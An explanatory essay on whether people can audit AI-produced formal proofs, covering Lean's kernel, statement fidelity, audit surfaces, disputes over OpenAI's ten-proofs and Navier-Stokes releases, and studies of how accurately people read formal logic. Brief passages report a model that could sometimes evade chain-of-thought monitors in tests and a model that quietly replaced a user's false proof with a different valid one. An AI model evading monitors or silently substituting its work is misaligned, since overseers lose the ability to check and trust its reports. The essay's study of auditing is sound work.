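# Can people still audit formal reasoning as AI systems grow more complex?

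## What a formal proof is and what auditing one involves

Formal reasoning is reasoning in a fixed logical language, with rules exact enough for a program to check every step. Engineers use it to verify hardware, software and cryptographic protocols, and mathematicians have more recently begun using it to verify theorems. *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (Avigad, Commelin and colleagues, 2024) lists Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn launched in 1967, among the earliest proof-checking programs. For most of the time since then, people wrote the proofs and machines checked them. Now AI models write proofs too, some of them millions of lines long, and it is no longer obvious what is left for a person to check.

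Auditing a piece of formal reasoning means that a person checks, with any tools that help, whether people can rely on it for a stated purpose. A mathematician who only wants to cite a theorem needs less from an audit than one who wants to learn from the proof.

The problem arises both with AI models that write formal proofs and with systems that themselves reason by explicit rules. The proof-writing models have advanced quickly, and Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the proof language Lean, keeps a dated list of them. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof performed at the level of a silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, its successor, AlphaProof Nexus, proved nine problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

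Rule-based systems look quite different. Suppose a hospital loads thousands of statements about drugs and patients into a program that derives consequences from them. From "amoxicillin is a penicillin", "every penicillin is an antibiotic" and "this patient takes amoxicillin", the program concludes that the patient takes an antibiotic. Those three premises form a justification, which is a set of premises from which the conclusion follows, but would no longer follow if any one of them were removed. The inference is trivial, but finding the right three premises among thousands is hard.

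### One small theorem, three ways

The claim that the sum of two even numbers is even has a short proof in English. An even number is twice some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2k and 2m. Their sum is 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is also twice a whole number.

The same argument in Lean, adapted from Lean's tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, looks like this:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ c, n = 2 * c

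theorem even_plus_even (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) :=
  Exists.elim ha (fun k (hk : a = 2 * k) =>
  Exists.elim hb (fun m (hm : b = 2 * m) =>
    Exists.intro (k + m)
      (calc a + b
        _ = 2 * k + 2 * m := by rw [hk, hm]
        _ = 2 * (k + m)   := by rw [Nat.mul_add])))
```

The line that begins with `def` defines `IsEven n` to mean "there exists a natural number c such that n equals 2 times c" (the symbol ∃ means "there exists", and `Nat` is the type of natural numbers). The theorem that follows has two hypotheses, labelled `ha` and `hb`, and its conclusion comes after the last colon before `:=`. The hypotheses and conclusion, together with the definition they use, make up the formal statement. The statement applies to every a and every b, because Lean automatically adds a "for every" that isn't written in the code.

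Everything after the theorem's `:=` is proof. It uses inference rules, which are fixed patterns for what may follow from what. `Exists.intro` proves that something exists from an example and a proof that the example has the required property. `Exists.elim` starts from the fact that a suitable number exists and lets the proof give it a name, here `k`, and reason with it, provided the final conclusion does not contain that name. The `calc` block chains equalities, and `rw` replaces a term with another that equals it. `Nat.mul_add` is the law that x(y + z) = xy + xz. It is a lemma, a result with its own proof that later proofs can reuse.

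An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. Lean's *Language Reference* lists three standard axioms, one of which lets a proof treat two propositions as equal when each implies the other.

With these pieces in hand, a formal proof is a sequence of steps in a fixed logical language, each licensed by a stated rule, leading from axioms to a statement. A proof trace is the record of which steps and premises led to a conclusion, in a form that a person can read from the conclusion backward. For the even-number theorem it looks like this:

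| Step | Claim | Why it holds | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + b is even | k + m is the number that the definition asks for | 2 |
| 2 | a + b = 2(k + m) | chaining two equalities | 3, 4 |
| 3 | a + b = 2k + 2m | replacing equals by equals | 5, 6 |
| 4 | 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) | the lemma `Nat.mul_add` | Lean's library |
| 5 | a = 2k | the definition of even | 7 |
| 6 | b = 2m | the definition of even | 8 |
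| 7 | a is even | hypothesis `ha` | – |
| 8 | b is even | hypothesis `hb` | – |

A reader starts at step 1 and traces each claim to its source. Two of the branches end at the hypotheses. The branch through step 4 continues into the library, where the lemma has its own proof that traces back to the definitions of addition and multiplication. Most readers would stop at the lemma's name, which means deciding to trust the lemma, though that decision is easy here.

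### What the author writes and what the kernel checks

Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are programs in which people, and now AI models, write and check formal proofs. Each has a kernel, the small part that alone decides whether a proof passes. According to Lean's reference manual, the Lean kernel "does nothing other than check proof terms". A proof term is one long expression in a stripped-down core language, with every rule and argument spelled out.

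Authors rarely type such terms in full. *Mathematics in Lean*, another tutorial, explains that they can either write the expression down or give Lean instructions for constructing it, called tactics, such as `rw`. A translation stage called elaboration expands abbreviations, runs the tactics and fills in whatever the author left out. The kernel then tests the result against the rules. Rocq Prover's *Core language* documents the same division for Rocq.

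Even a short proof script can differ greatly from the term it produces. In a proof about eigenvectors, the vectors that a linear map merely rescales, Avigad and colleagues write one step as the tactic `simp` and the names of two hypotheses. Written out by hand, that step takes five rewrites: one splits the map over a sum, two move scalars outside the map, and two apply the hypotheses. Sometimes the script doesn't even determine which theorem it proves. In Lean's tutorial, the proof text `⟨0, hg⟩`, where `hg` is the fact that g(0, 0) = 0, proves four different theorems, including "some x satisfies g(x, x) = x" and "some x satisfies g(x, x) = 0". Lean infers from the statement which one is meant. When set to show hidden arguments, Lean prints the character `0` as `@OfNat.ofNat Nat (nat_lit 0) (instOfNatNat (nat_lit 0))`.

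So a person who reads the script reads instructions for building the full derivation, which nobody would want to read. The kernel does not depend on the tactics being right. If a buggy tactic constructs a bad term, the kernel rejects it. The kernel could also have a bug, so auditors may run an independent checker, a separately written program that rechecks a proof the kernel has accepted. Logic solvers can work similarly. The solver can use any search method, and it outputs a certificate, a machine-checkable record that its answer is right.

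The remaining part is the shared library, which for Lean is Mathlib. In November 2024 it held more than 80,000 definitions and 160,000 theorems in about 1.5 million lines, according to Avigad and colleagues. Over 300 people had contributed, and teams of reviewers and maintainers oversee what is added. The library lets people reuse existing proofs, but for an auditor its definitions matter at least as much. Many people have already examined what those definitions mean, so an auditor has less to examine in a statement that uses them than in one with fifty private definitions.

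Definitions can also make the statement people read different from the one the kernel checks. *PA006H · theorem*, an entry in an online library of arithmetic theorems, prints the even-number result twice, once with the symbol "Even" and once with each occurrence expanded into "there exists a number such that". The kernel checks the expanded version, though readers will naturally use the shorter one.

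### Formal proofs and chains of thought

The kernel accepts or rejects a proof based only on the proof term. The proof's validity doesn't depend on whether a mathematician found it over ten years or a language model found it after a million failed attempts.

A language model's chain of thought is the text the model writes on its way to an answer. It often reads like an argument, and may be a good one, but no fixed rule determines whether one sentence follows from the last. People also read it as evidence of how the model reached its answer, which is a purpose a formal proof never serves. It can be misleading evidence even when every sentence in it is true, because the model may have computed the answer in some other way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra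 could sometimes evade monitors in tests designed to make it try. OpenAI concluded that alignment auditing needs techniques beyond examining the chain of thought.

Because a proof's validity does not depend on its origin, a valid proof is no evidence about the model that produced it, what else that model did, or whether it can be trusted with the next task. A Lean file is also a program, and opening it can run code, so we can trust the kernel's verdict only as far as we are sure that the kernel received the term and the statement in question. For this reason, Lean's developers recommend checking unreviewed AI-generated proofs as carefully as deliberately deceptive ones.

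### Four questions for an audit

An audit may ask any of these:

1. Does every step follow?
2. Does the statement say what its author meant?
3. What does the conclusion rest on?
4. Why is it true?

For the even-number theorem, one person can settle all four in a few minutes. Even here, though, they are separate questions, and a shorter version of the proof, modelled on the tutorial's own, makes that easy to see:

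```
theorem even_plus_even (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨k, hk⟩, ⟨m, hm⟩ =>
    ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The kernel checks that each step follows. If the 2 in the definition of `IsEven` is changed to a 3, the proof still passes unedited, because the number 2 appears nowhere in it. The theorem is still named `even_plus_even`, but it is now about multiples of three. It has lost statement fidelity, the match between the formal statement and the informal question or requirement behind it. As LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* puts it, "Lean verifies what you stated, not what you meant." The guide gives the example of a sorting program. A proof that its output has the same length as its input can be valid even if the program doesn't sort.

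No program can determine what the author meant, so a person has to check that the formal text matches it. The part of a formal development that a person must read to do this is its audit surface. In the example, the audit surface is the definition and the statement, perhaps three lines. It does not include the proof, so it would stay the same size even if the proof were a thousand times longer.

Auditing also involves checking what the conclusion rests on. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that an author puts where a proof is still missing. If someone had left `Nat.mul_add` unproved in this way, the even-number theorem would still get the blue check marks that Lean's editor shows beside a finished proof, because the gap is in a lemma and not in the theorem's own text. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem would expose the gap. The hospital's program can fail in a related way. Its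 inference about antibiotics may be valid and its trace complete, but the conclusion can still be false if somebody recorded the wrong drug for the patient.

Then there is the reason why the result holds. In the short proof, replace the bracketed `rw` command with `omega`, Lean's automatic solver for linear arithmetic. The kernel accepts that too, and the one informative step, taking out the common factor of 2, disappears from the page. A person who wants the reason back needs an exposition: an account of the proof written so that people can understand why the result holds. (Whether the result was worth proving is yet another matter. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, notes that Lean will happily certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.)

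As formal systems grow, the four questions about auditing them increasingly get different answers. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib organizations certified both the statement and the steps of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some 17 million lines long, within a day of its release. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof. Its steps could be audited in about a day, but its reasons so far have not been. Anyone who uses the word "auditable" about a large formal system therefore has to say which of the four questions they want answered.

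## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

How much work it takes to check statement fidelity depends mainly on the definitions behind the statement. An auditor can go about it in this order:

1. Copy the statement into a file of its own, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The best time to do this is before the proof exists. Cârstea and Oksanen (2026), in *Formal proof of an anisotropic Calderón uniqueness theorem*, did so for a version of the Calderón problem, which asks whether electrical measurements on the surface of a body determine what is inside it. They published the target on 8 October 2026 and only then set AI tools to work on the proof. A program called a comparator can confirm that the finished proof proves exactly that target and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.
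2. List every definition the statement uses, and every definition those use in turn, until each branch ends in the shared library.
3. Replace local definitions with library ones wherever the library has the notion. Where that is impractical, prove in Lean that the local definition and the library's are equivalent.
4. Test the remaining definitions on cases with known answers. `IsEven` should hold for 4 and fail for 7. Zero, the empty set and other edge cases deserve the most attention, because a Lean function has to return a value for every input, and library authors choose a default where mathematics has none. Dividing by zero, for example, gives zero.
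5. Prove a few simple consequences that ought to hold. Cârstea and Oksanen's theorem is that two bodies with the same surface measurements differ only by a change of coordinates. They also proved the easy converse, that such a change leaves the measurements alone. A badly wrong definition would probably have broken that proof.
6. Check that the hypotheses can all hold at once, by constructing an object that satisfies them.
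7. Have a person or a language model that has not seen the source translate the statement back into ordinary language, and compare the result with the source.

Default values are the least obvious hazard here. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, simplified here. A textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 always solve the equation, so r is undefined too. But a Lean translation that uses the library function `sInf` for "smallest" still compiles. The function returns 0 for an empty set, so n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the identity is true. An auditor who tried to prove that the set has a member would find the problem at once.

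### Two ways to prove too little

Suppose an engineer wants a guarantee that a countdown timer reaches zero, and `f n` is the number the timer shows after n ticks:

```
theorem countdown_ends (f : Nat → Nat)
    (h : ∀ n, f (n + 1) < f n) : ∃ n, f n = 0
```

The hypothesis `h` requires every tick to lower the number, and the conclusion is that the number is 0 at some tick. A timer that starts at 3, for example, goes to 2, 1 and 0, and then would need a natural number below 0. No timer satisfies `h`, so the theorem looks right but applies to nothing, and logicians call such a theorem vacuous. Under the same hypothesis, Lean would also accept a proof that the timer never reaches 0, since anything follows from a contradiction.

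The fix is to require a drop only when the number isn't 0, which in Lean is `∀ n, f n ≠ 0 → f (n + 1) < f n`. The auditor can then show that the new hypothesis is satisfiable by giving the example `f n = 3 - n`, which works because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0.

A different failure comes from the order of "for every" and "there exists". Compare two versions of a promise about a server's response time:

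```
∀ request, ∃ limit, time request ≤ limit
∃ limit, ∀ request, time request ≤ limit
```

The upper line is true of any server that eventually answers, because the limit for each request can be the time that request took. The lower line requires one limit for all requests, which is what a customer would take a guarantee to mean.

Careful people make this mistake too. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74 percent. Thomas Hales led the project that proved it formally. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, report Scharf's 2017 observation that Hales's statement differs from the intended one. It bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where the constant c depends on the packing. The intended statement uses the same c for all packings.

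How much this matters depends on what the theorem is for. For any single packing, c/r goes to zero as the ball grows, so both versions give the correct limiting density. But the weaker version tells someone nothing about how densely balls can fill a container of radius 1,000, because c may be a million for another packing. If c could also depend on r, the bound would be trivial, since no density exceeds 1 and c = 0.26r would always satisfy it.

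### Fetzer's argument and the regress

In 1988 James Fetzer argued in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science journal, that formal verification cannot establish that a program will behave as intended on a physical machine. A derivation connects formal objects only with each other. The link between a program's text and a machine isn't a formal relation, so a derivation can't prove anything about it.

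Kallel and El Louadi apply this to mathematics. Suppose we want a program to check that a formal statement S captures an informal question Q. The program can only compare formal objects, so somebody has to give it a formal version of Q, S′. We then need to know whether S′ captures Q, which is the problem we started with. The regress stops only when a person judges that some formal object captures the informal question. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that statement fidelity is "not a task awaiting a better tool".

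The regress does seem to rule out mechanical certainty, but it doesn't rule out mechanical help, so it doesn't justify Kallel and El Louadi in calling the final judgement "unaided". For example, if Lean proves that a definition of "even" applies to 7, a person only has to judge that 7 is odd to see that the definition is wrong. Moving from S to S′ can also be progress, perhaps because S′ is much easier to judge or because other people wrote it independently. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a formalization concerning the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any program can solve a certain class of logic puzzles. Cârstea and Oksanen cite an independently checked Lean argument that relates the two formalizations. Agreement between separate teams is evidence that neither made a mistake the other avoided, though AI models with similar training may well make the same mistakes.

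Bastounis and colleagues add a limit from the theory of computation. No program can decide in general whether a definition like the textbook's r defines anything, even if it could solve the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops), and people have no general method either. This again limits certainty across all possible texts, but an auditor has only one text to check, and the example with x + y = n takes one line to settle.

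Automated help with checking faithfulness has been unreliable so far. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined a book for which Meta claimed success on 56 percent of the target statements, and who reported that he couldn't find one without a fatal error. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated audit by Bourigault and colleagues that classified only about 43 percent of proved statements as faithful. An auditor learns something definite when a program finds a fault, but rather little when it finds none.

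### The ten-proofs release and its audits

The largest measurement of an audit surface so far comes from Kallel and El Louadi. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten problems in mathematics and computer science, with Lean proofs in a public repository called ten-proofs. The repository keeps the statements in separate files, which made them easy to measure:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
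| Lean proofs | 20.6 MB |
| Statements for a person to read | 55.6 KB, or 0.263 percent of the total |
| Theorem statements | 38, in 12 files |
| Local definitions | 218 |
| Recorded review status | "agent-reviewed" |

So an auditor has little to read. The hard part is comparing each of the 218 definitions with the standard notion. The file on spherical codes has 60 of them, while those on non-sofic groups and multicolour Ramsey numbers have 3 each. Kallel and El Louadi criticize OpenAI for writing its own definitions when Mathlib was available. But OpenAI could have avoided this only for notions that Mathlib already had, and their count doesn't separate those from the rest.

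Their paper is a preprint, and neither author is a mathematician: Kallel is a strategy consultant and El Louadi works at a management school in Tunis. They take no position on the mathematics. The measurements are reproducible from the repository, so the authors' field hardly matters for those. It matters more for their list of six kinds of mismatch, which they offer as a checklist and haven't yet tried on a large collection of statements:

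| What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| A quantifier has the wrong scope | The constant c in the Kepler bound |
| A more tractable statement replaces the intended one | Hales formalized density in a finite container, with an error term, instead of density in the limit |
| A local definition replaces a library one | The 218 definitions in ten-proofs |
| The statement covers a narrower range of objects | A rigidity condition on groups, tested only on some of the spaces it should cover |
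| An object meets a hypothesis formally, but its relation to the intended objects is in doubt | The disputed counterexample to Connes's conjecture |
| A private encoding replaces the standard model of computation | A file with its own Turing machines and its own definition of the complexity class NP |

The fourth row raises a question that a specialist can settle in a minute but hardly anyone else can settle. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and OpenAI's definition of property (T), the rigidity condition, considers only spaces in the same universe as the group. Kallel and El Louadi leave open whether this restriction is harmless. It is harmless for countable groups, by a standard argument: the vectors that matter generate a small subspace, and every space that small has a copy in the lowest universe.

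They argue from such cases that when proofs are cheap, expert readers become the bottleneck. Laboratories can produce checked claims as fast as their budgets allow, and OpenAI reported computing costs below $2,000 per problem. Experts can audit only H/a claims a month, where H is the number of reading hours available in their field each month and a is the number of hours one audit takes. If twenty specialists can each spare ten hours a month and an audit takes forty, they can audit five claims a month, however many arrive. Mechanical checking also removes a safeguard, because people who read a proof line by line had to understand its objects and so tended to notice when the statement made no sense.

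The argument works only if both H and a stay constant. Kallel and El Louadi concede that H may grow over decades as more mathematicians learn formal languages, and their own advice to use library definitions would lower a. Their main evidence is also thin, since it contrasts ten-proofs with only one other OpenAI result, on unit distances, which five mathematicians rewrote for human readers the day it came out.

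Still, it would help to know which claims a person has audited, and they propose four levels. At the first, only the kernel has checked the proof. At the second, where they put ten-proofs, the author has also separated the statements for audit. At the third, a named expert has audited the statement. At the fourth, somebody has also argued in print that the statement matches the informal question.

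Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, give a more favourable picture of the same release. They examined 18 assessments covering all ten chapters of OpenAI's manuscript and found no surviving confirmed error in any principal result. Their main reservation concerns Chapter 8, where one of two reviewers found the analysis too compressed to verify. An early audit of Chapter 6 reported an error but later withdrew it, because the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, turning a probability of failure into a probability of success. The reviewer's objection was sound for the altered formula but did not apply to OpenAI's original.

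Sienicki and Sienicki organized the review project and wrote part of it, so they aren't independent of it, and they warn that 18 documents don't mean 18 independent reviewers. Their chapter-by-chapter summary covers the written arguments, which a reviewer can confirm without opening the Lean file. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to, because people did check much of the mathematics, but there is little sign that people checked the 218 definitions.

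### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

In 1982 Alain Connes conjectured that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra built from them, the group von Neumann algebra. These groups have property (T) and infinite conjugacy classes. The second condition means, roughly, that every element except the identity has infinitely many variants under the group's own symmetries. OpenAI's release contains a purported counterexample, consisting of infinitely many different groups of this kind with the same algebra.

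Within a day, someone published a critique claiming that OpenAI's groups lack infinite conjugacy classes. According to Kallel and El Louadi, a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, commentators found an apparent error in its group theory, and the critic's stated institution seemed to exist only as a website. After four weeks the dispute was still open, and some participants were asking language models which side was right. Kallel and El Louadi found no sign that a qualified specialist had read the 223-line formal statement and reported what it means.

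They also hold that reading the statement alone couldn't settle this objection, which seems to concede too much. By their own account, the Lean statement includes the condition on conjugacy classes and defines it in the standard way. If the kernel accepted a proof of that statement, then the groups in it satisfy the condition, unless the kernel is faulty or another definition in the 223 lines is wrong. The objection might still hold against the written manuscript, which the kernel did not check.

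The conjecture's status no longer depends on who was right. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, constructs a different counterexample, a single pair of groups, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement, and used Lean to check selected parts. His preprint doesn't verify OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family. The evidence for that claim is the Lean proof and the one favourable assessment that Sienicki and Sienicki found for the chapter. The reference site MathWorld has adopted the claim, but Sienicki and Sienicki rightly count such entries as recognition rather than certification.

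### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

A formal statement can match the intended claim even when the formal proof differs from the published one. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a written proof and a Lean formalization of the result that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. GPT-6 Astra did the formalization and verification in 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

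Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with its Lean formalization and found two intermediate steps that don't match. One is a lemma that bounds the derivatives of a function's transform by derivatives of the function itself. To bound m derivatives of the transform, the paper requires m + 4 derivatives of the function. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5 because its proof sums a different series, so Lean has verified a weaker lemma than the one in the paper.

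The other step bounds a pressure term in an argument that two solutions must be equal. The paper's bound uses only the size of the difference between the solutions, while the bound in the Lean proof also uses the gradient of that difference. The paper's bound can't be derived from the Lean one.

A smaller example from the same authors shows how this happens. They gave Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and asked for the argument in Lean. The false proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct roots. A user who saw only that Lean accepted the proof could easily conclude that the original argument was right. When an AI system revises its code until Lean accepts it, nothing in the process requires the code to follow the text.

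Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That is plausible, and the theorem would still hold. The Lean proof needs only the weaker lemma, so an error in the stronger one wouldn't affect the result either. But this also means that the Lean proof doesn't show that the paper's proof is correct. Anyone who cites the paper's version of the lemma because of the formalization is relying on something Lean hasn't checked. This matters all the more because people will try to learn from the paper. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed its 166 pages to be technically correct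 but very difficult to read.

In OpenAI's October release, a manuscript and the neighbouring Lean proof on the Calderón problem were about different theorems. The manuscript, which Cârstea and Oksanen worked from, claims that measurements determine the interior of a smooth body. The Lean proof shows that they don't for certain rougher materials. OpenAI's notes list the mismatch, but readers have to check the notes to find it.

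Models can help find such mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues named the lemma and the bound that worried them, Astra described each discrepancy in just over three minutes, but confirming the examples by hand was "delicate and highly time consuming".

### Keeping the audit surface small

A more optimistic view is that checking statements is a small task, and that good design can keep it small. Kallel and El Louadi's own estimates lend this view some support. They think the right reader could get through the 223 lines of the Connes statement in an afternoon, although certifying them might take days. Some targets are easier still, such as the Riemann hypothesis, which Mathlib already defines.

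Chen and colleagues built their platform, Prove2Me, around this idea. People use it to organize formalization projects, called missions, and AI agents write the proofs. Before a mission starts, a person audits the main theorem, the definitions behind it, and the milestone lemmas that structure the proof. The agents can then add any number of intermediate lemmas, which nobody has to audit. A useless or false lemma can't undermine the main theorem, because the kernel still has to accept a complete proof of the audited statement.

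The captain, who proposes the mission, doesn't need to know Lean. One agent drafts the formal statements, and a second agent, which sees the Lean code but not the source, translates each one back into ordinary mathematics. The captain compares these translations with the source and must confirm each statement individually. A moderator then reviews the mission, and after publication nobody can edit the statements.

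For example, the formal statement of one Erdős problem is that one set of numbers exists exactly when another does. The read-back spelled out that the two sets needn't be related, that either may be empty, and that the case n = 0 is included. A source text would leave all of that implicit.

Proofs can also expose a bad statement. In another mission, an agent disproved a lemma that a different agent had proposed. The disproof revealed a missing boundary condition, and the first agent repaired the lemma.

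Bastounis and colleagues rightly object that a back-translation may itself be unfaithful. But it hides a mistake in the formal statement only if its own error happens to restore the source's meaning, which is unlikely if the errors are random. They may not be random, because a model that recognizes a famous theorem from its name may write down the famous version, much as Astra quietly corrected the false factorization. Prove2Me withholds the source, but the example that Chen and colleagues print still has its descriptive names and a comment. Replacing the names with meaningless labels before the read-back would remove the cue they give.

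The missions show that the proofs can grow without adding to the audit. In one, six agents produced 151,000 lines of Lean for a textbook in 13 days. Chen and colleagues report lines, costs and days, but not how often a confirmed statement turned out to be wrong. Although the platform can make a captain click on every statement, it can't ensure careful reading, and how accurately people read such statements is a separate empirical question. The completed missions also mostly formalize textbooks and published papers, which give auditors a settled source to compare against. New research often needs new definitions, so a small audit surface may be harder to achieve there.

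### Specifications for software

For software, the specification takes the place of the theorem. A specification that only requires a sorting program's output to have the right length is too weak. Requiring the output to be in order isn't enough by itself, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies that. Even the two requirements together allow a program that replaces every number with 0. The specification has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times, in order. Checking whether a specification rejects deliberately bad programs like these is the software version of testing a definition on known cases.

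Kallel and El Louadi say this could matter a great deal in cryptography. Ten-proofs includes a result on the hardness of the closest vector problem, which underlies some encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and OpenAI stated it with 40 local definitions. They recommend that a named person be given time to review such a specification before anyone relies on the proof. Software reviewers also face a difficulty that mathematicians mostly don't, because what a program's users need may not be written down anywhere and can change after the proof is finished. A formal statement of Connes's conjecture, by contrast, can be checked against decades of papers.

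## How well people read formal logic

When an audit reaches a question that no program can settle, the result depends on a person reading formulas correctly. Many researchers assume that people can do this. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. None reported an experiment in which outsiders tried to interpret the specifications.

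### Judging a robot's specification

Siu and colleagues ran such an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw starting positions in a grid version of capture the flag, and a specification that limited what the blue team could do. A much simplified specification might look like this:

```
F[0,30] (blue has the flag) ∧ G[0,30] (distance to red ≥ 2)
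```

`F` means "at some time in the interval" and `G` means "at every time in the interval". Blue wins by bringing the flag home without getting caught. The participant had to say whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins. Here the answer is no, because the formula doesn't require blue to return home. This omission is easy to miss because many plans that satisfy the formula would win anyway.

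Participants chose one of three answers: the specification is valid, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan that satisfies it loses. They got 13.6 out of 30 right on average, or 45 percent. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants who saw that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit.

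People mostly erred by accepting specifications they should have rejected. Most of their answers were right when the specification was valid, but most were wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This would mean they checked "some plan" instead of "every plan", a quantifier mistake much like the one in the server's response-time promise, though here the reader makes the mistake and the formula is correct. This is the worse kind of error for an audit because wrongly accepting a bad specification leaves the fault in place, while wrongly rejecting a good one wastes some time.

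Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little (its rank correlation with the score was 0.28). Participants who had it were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. So an expert's confidence is poor evidence that a specification is sound.

The 45 percent figure is weak evidence about professional auditors, because the participants were new to the game and worked without tools. An engineer with a week and a program that searches for losing plans would surely do better. On the other hand, these specifications were short, with only 17 to 49 symbols. Siu and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the same tendency to accept among computer scientists reading Z, a specification language for software.

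### A misreading that half a class shared

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied a simpler language, linear temporal logic, which describes a sequence of states without numerical time limits. The project began after two of them attended a talk whose speaker introduced the logic with a mistake that neither he nor his audience noticed. They asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas:

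| Participants | Wrong, formula to English | Wrong, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud (2022) | 24% | 47% |

Reading was easier than writing for every group. This is mildly encouraging for auditors, who mostly read, but the formulas were short and presented singly, and the researchers had all encountered the logic before.

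The most common misreading among the students concerned "until". Take a panel with a red and a green light, and the formula `Red U Green`, read "red until green". With the moments numbered from 0, it means:

```
∃ n, Green(n) ∧ ∀ m < n, Red(m)
```

The formula is true if green comes on at some moment and red is on at every moment before that. It is false if red stays on forever and green never comes on, but many readers think it's true in that case. About half of the 57 students made this mistake when translating formulas into English, as did nine of the 11 who thought aloud and two of the researchers.

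Everyday English encourages the mistake, since someone who says "I'll wait here until you call" hasn't promised that you will call. But if a theorem about a server has the hypothesis `Waiting U Reply`, it assumes that a reply eventually comes. An auditor who misses this will think that the theorem also covers a server that never answers.

Greenman and colleagues distinguish mistakes, which can come from tiredness or a slip of the hand, from misconceptions, which are wrong ideas about what something means. A second reader added to make an audit safer will probably catch a mistake, but may well share a misconception that half a class had.

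### Reviewing Lean statements

The best recent evidence about expert readers comes incidentally from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), which describes 50 theorem statements that people translated into Lean and reviewed by hand. After that review, the team ran AI audits on each file, with Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again. The audits found mistakes in the Lean version for 11 of the 50 papers, and the team confirmed and fixed them. For another seven, the audits found that the published theorem itself was false as printed, usually because it omitted a trivial assumption.

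Careful reviewers who knew Lean and could take their time still let through a faulty translation for 22 percent of the papers. The true figure may be higher, since the AI audits could also have missed some, though no further mistakes have been found since release. There was no control group, and the count excludes mistakes the reviewers had already caught, so it can't be used to calculate what share of mistakes a reviewer finds. The same paper notes that FormalConjectures, a repository of 3,604 formal statements, has merged 511 fixes for mistranslations, or about one for every seven statements.

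These results also improve the case for automated auditing because the programs found real faults that human reviewers had missed. That case had looked weak in Meta's textbook project.

How often a reader meets a faulty statement depends on which system wrote it. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. Their own agent's translations compiled 87.2 percent of the time, but only 57.7 percent of the statements were accepted as faithful by both judge models. Newer models did much better. GPT-5.2, one of the judges, accepted 83 percent of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21 percent of its own single-attempt translations.

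Better translations don't make a reader better at finding the remaining faults. If 83 statements in 100 are faithful, a reader who approves everything is right 83 percent of the time but misses all 17 unfaithful statements. Misjudgments also add up over long lists of definitions. A reader who misjudged only one definition in 50 would misjudge about four of the 218 in OpenAI's ten-proofs release.

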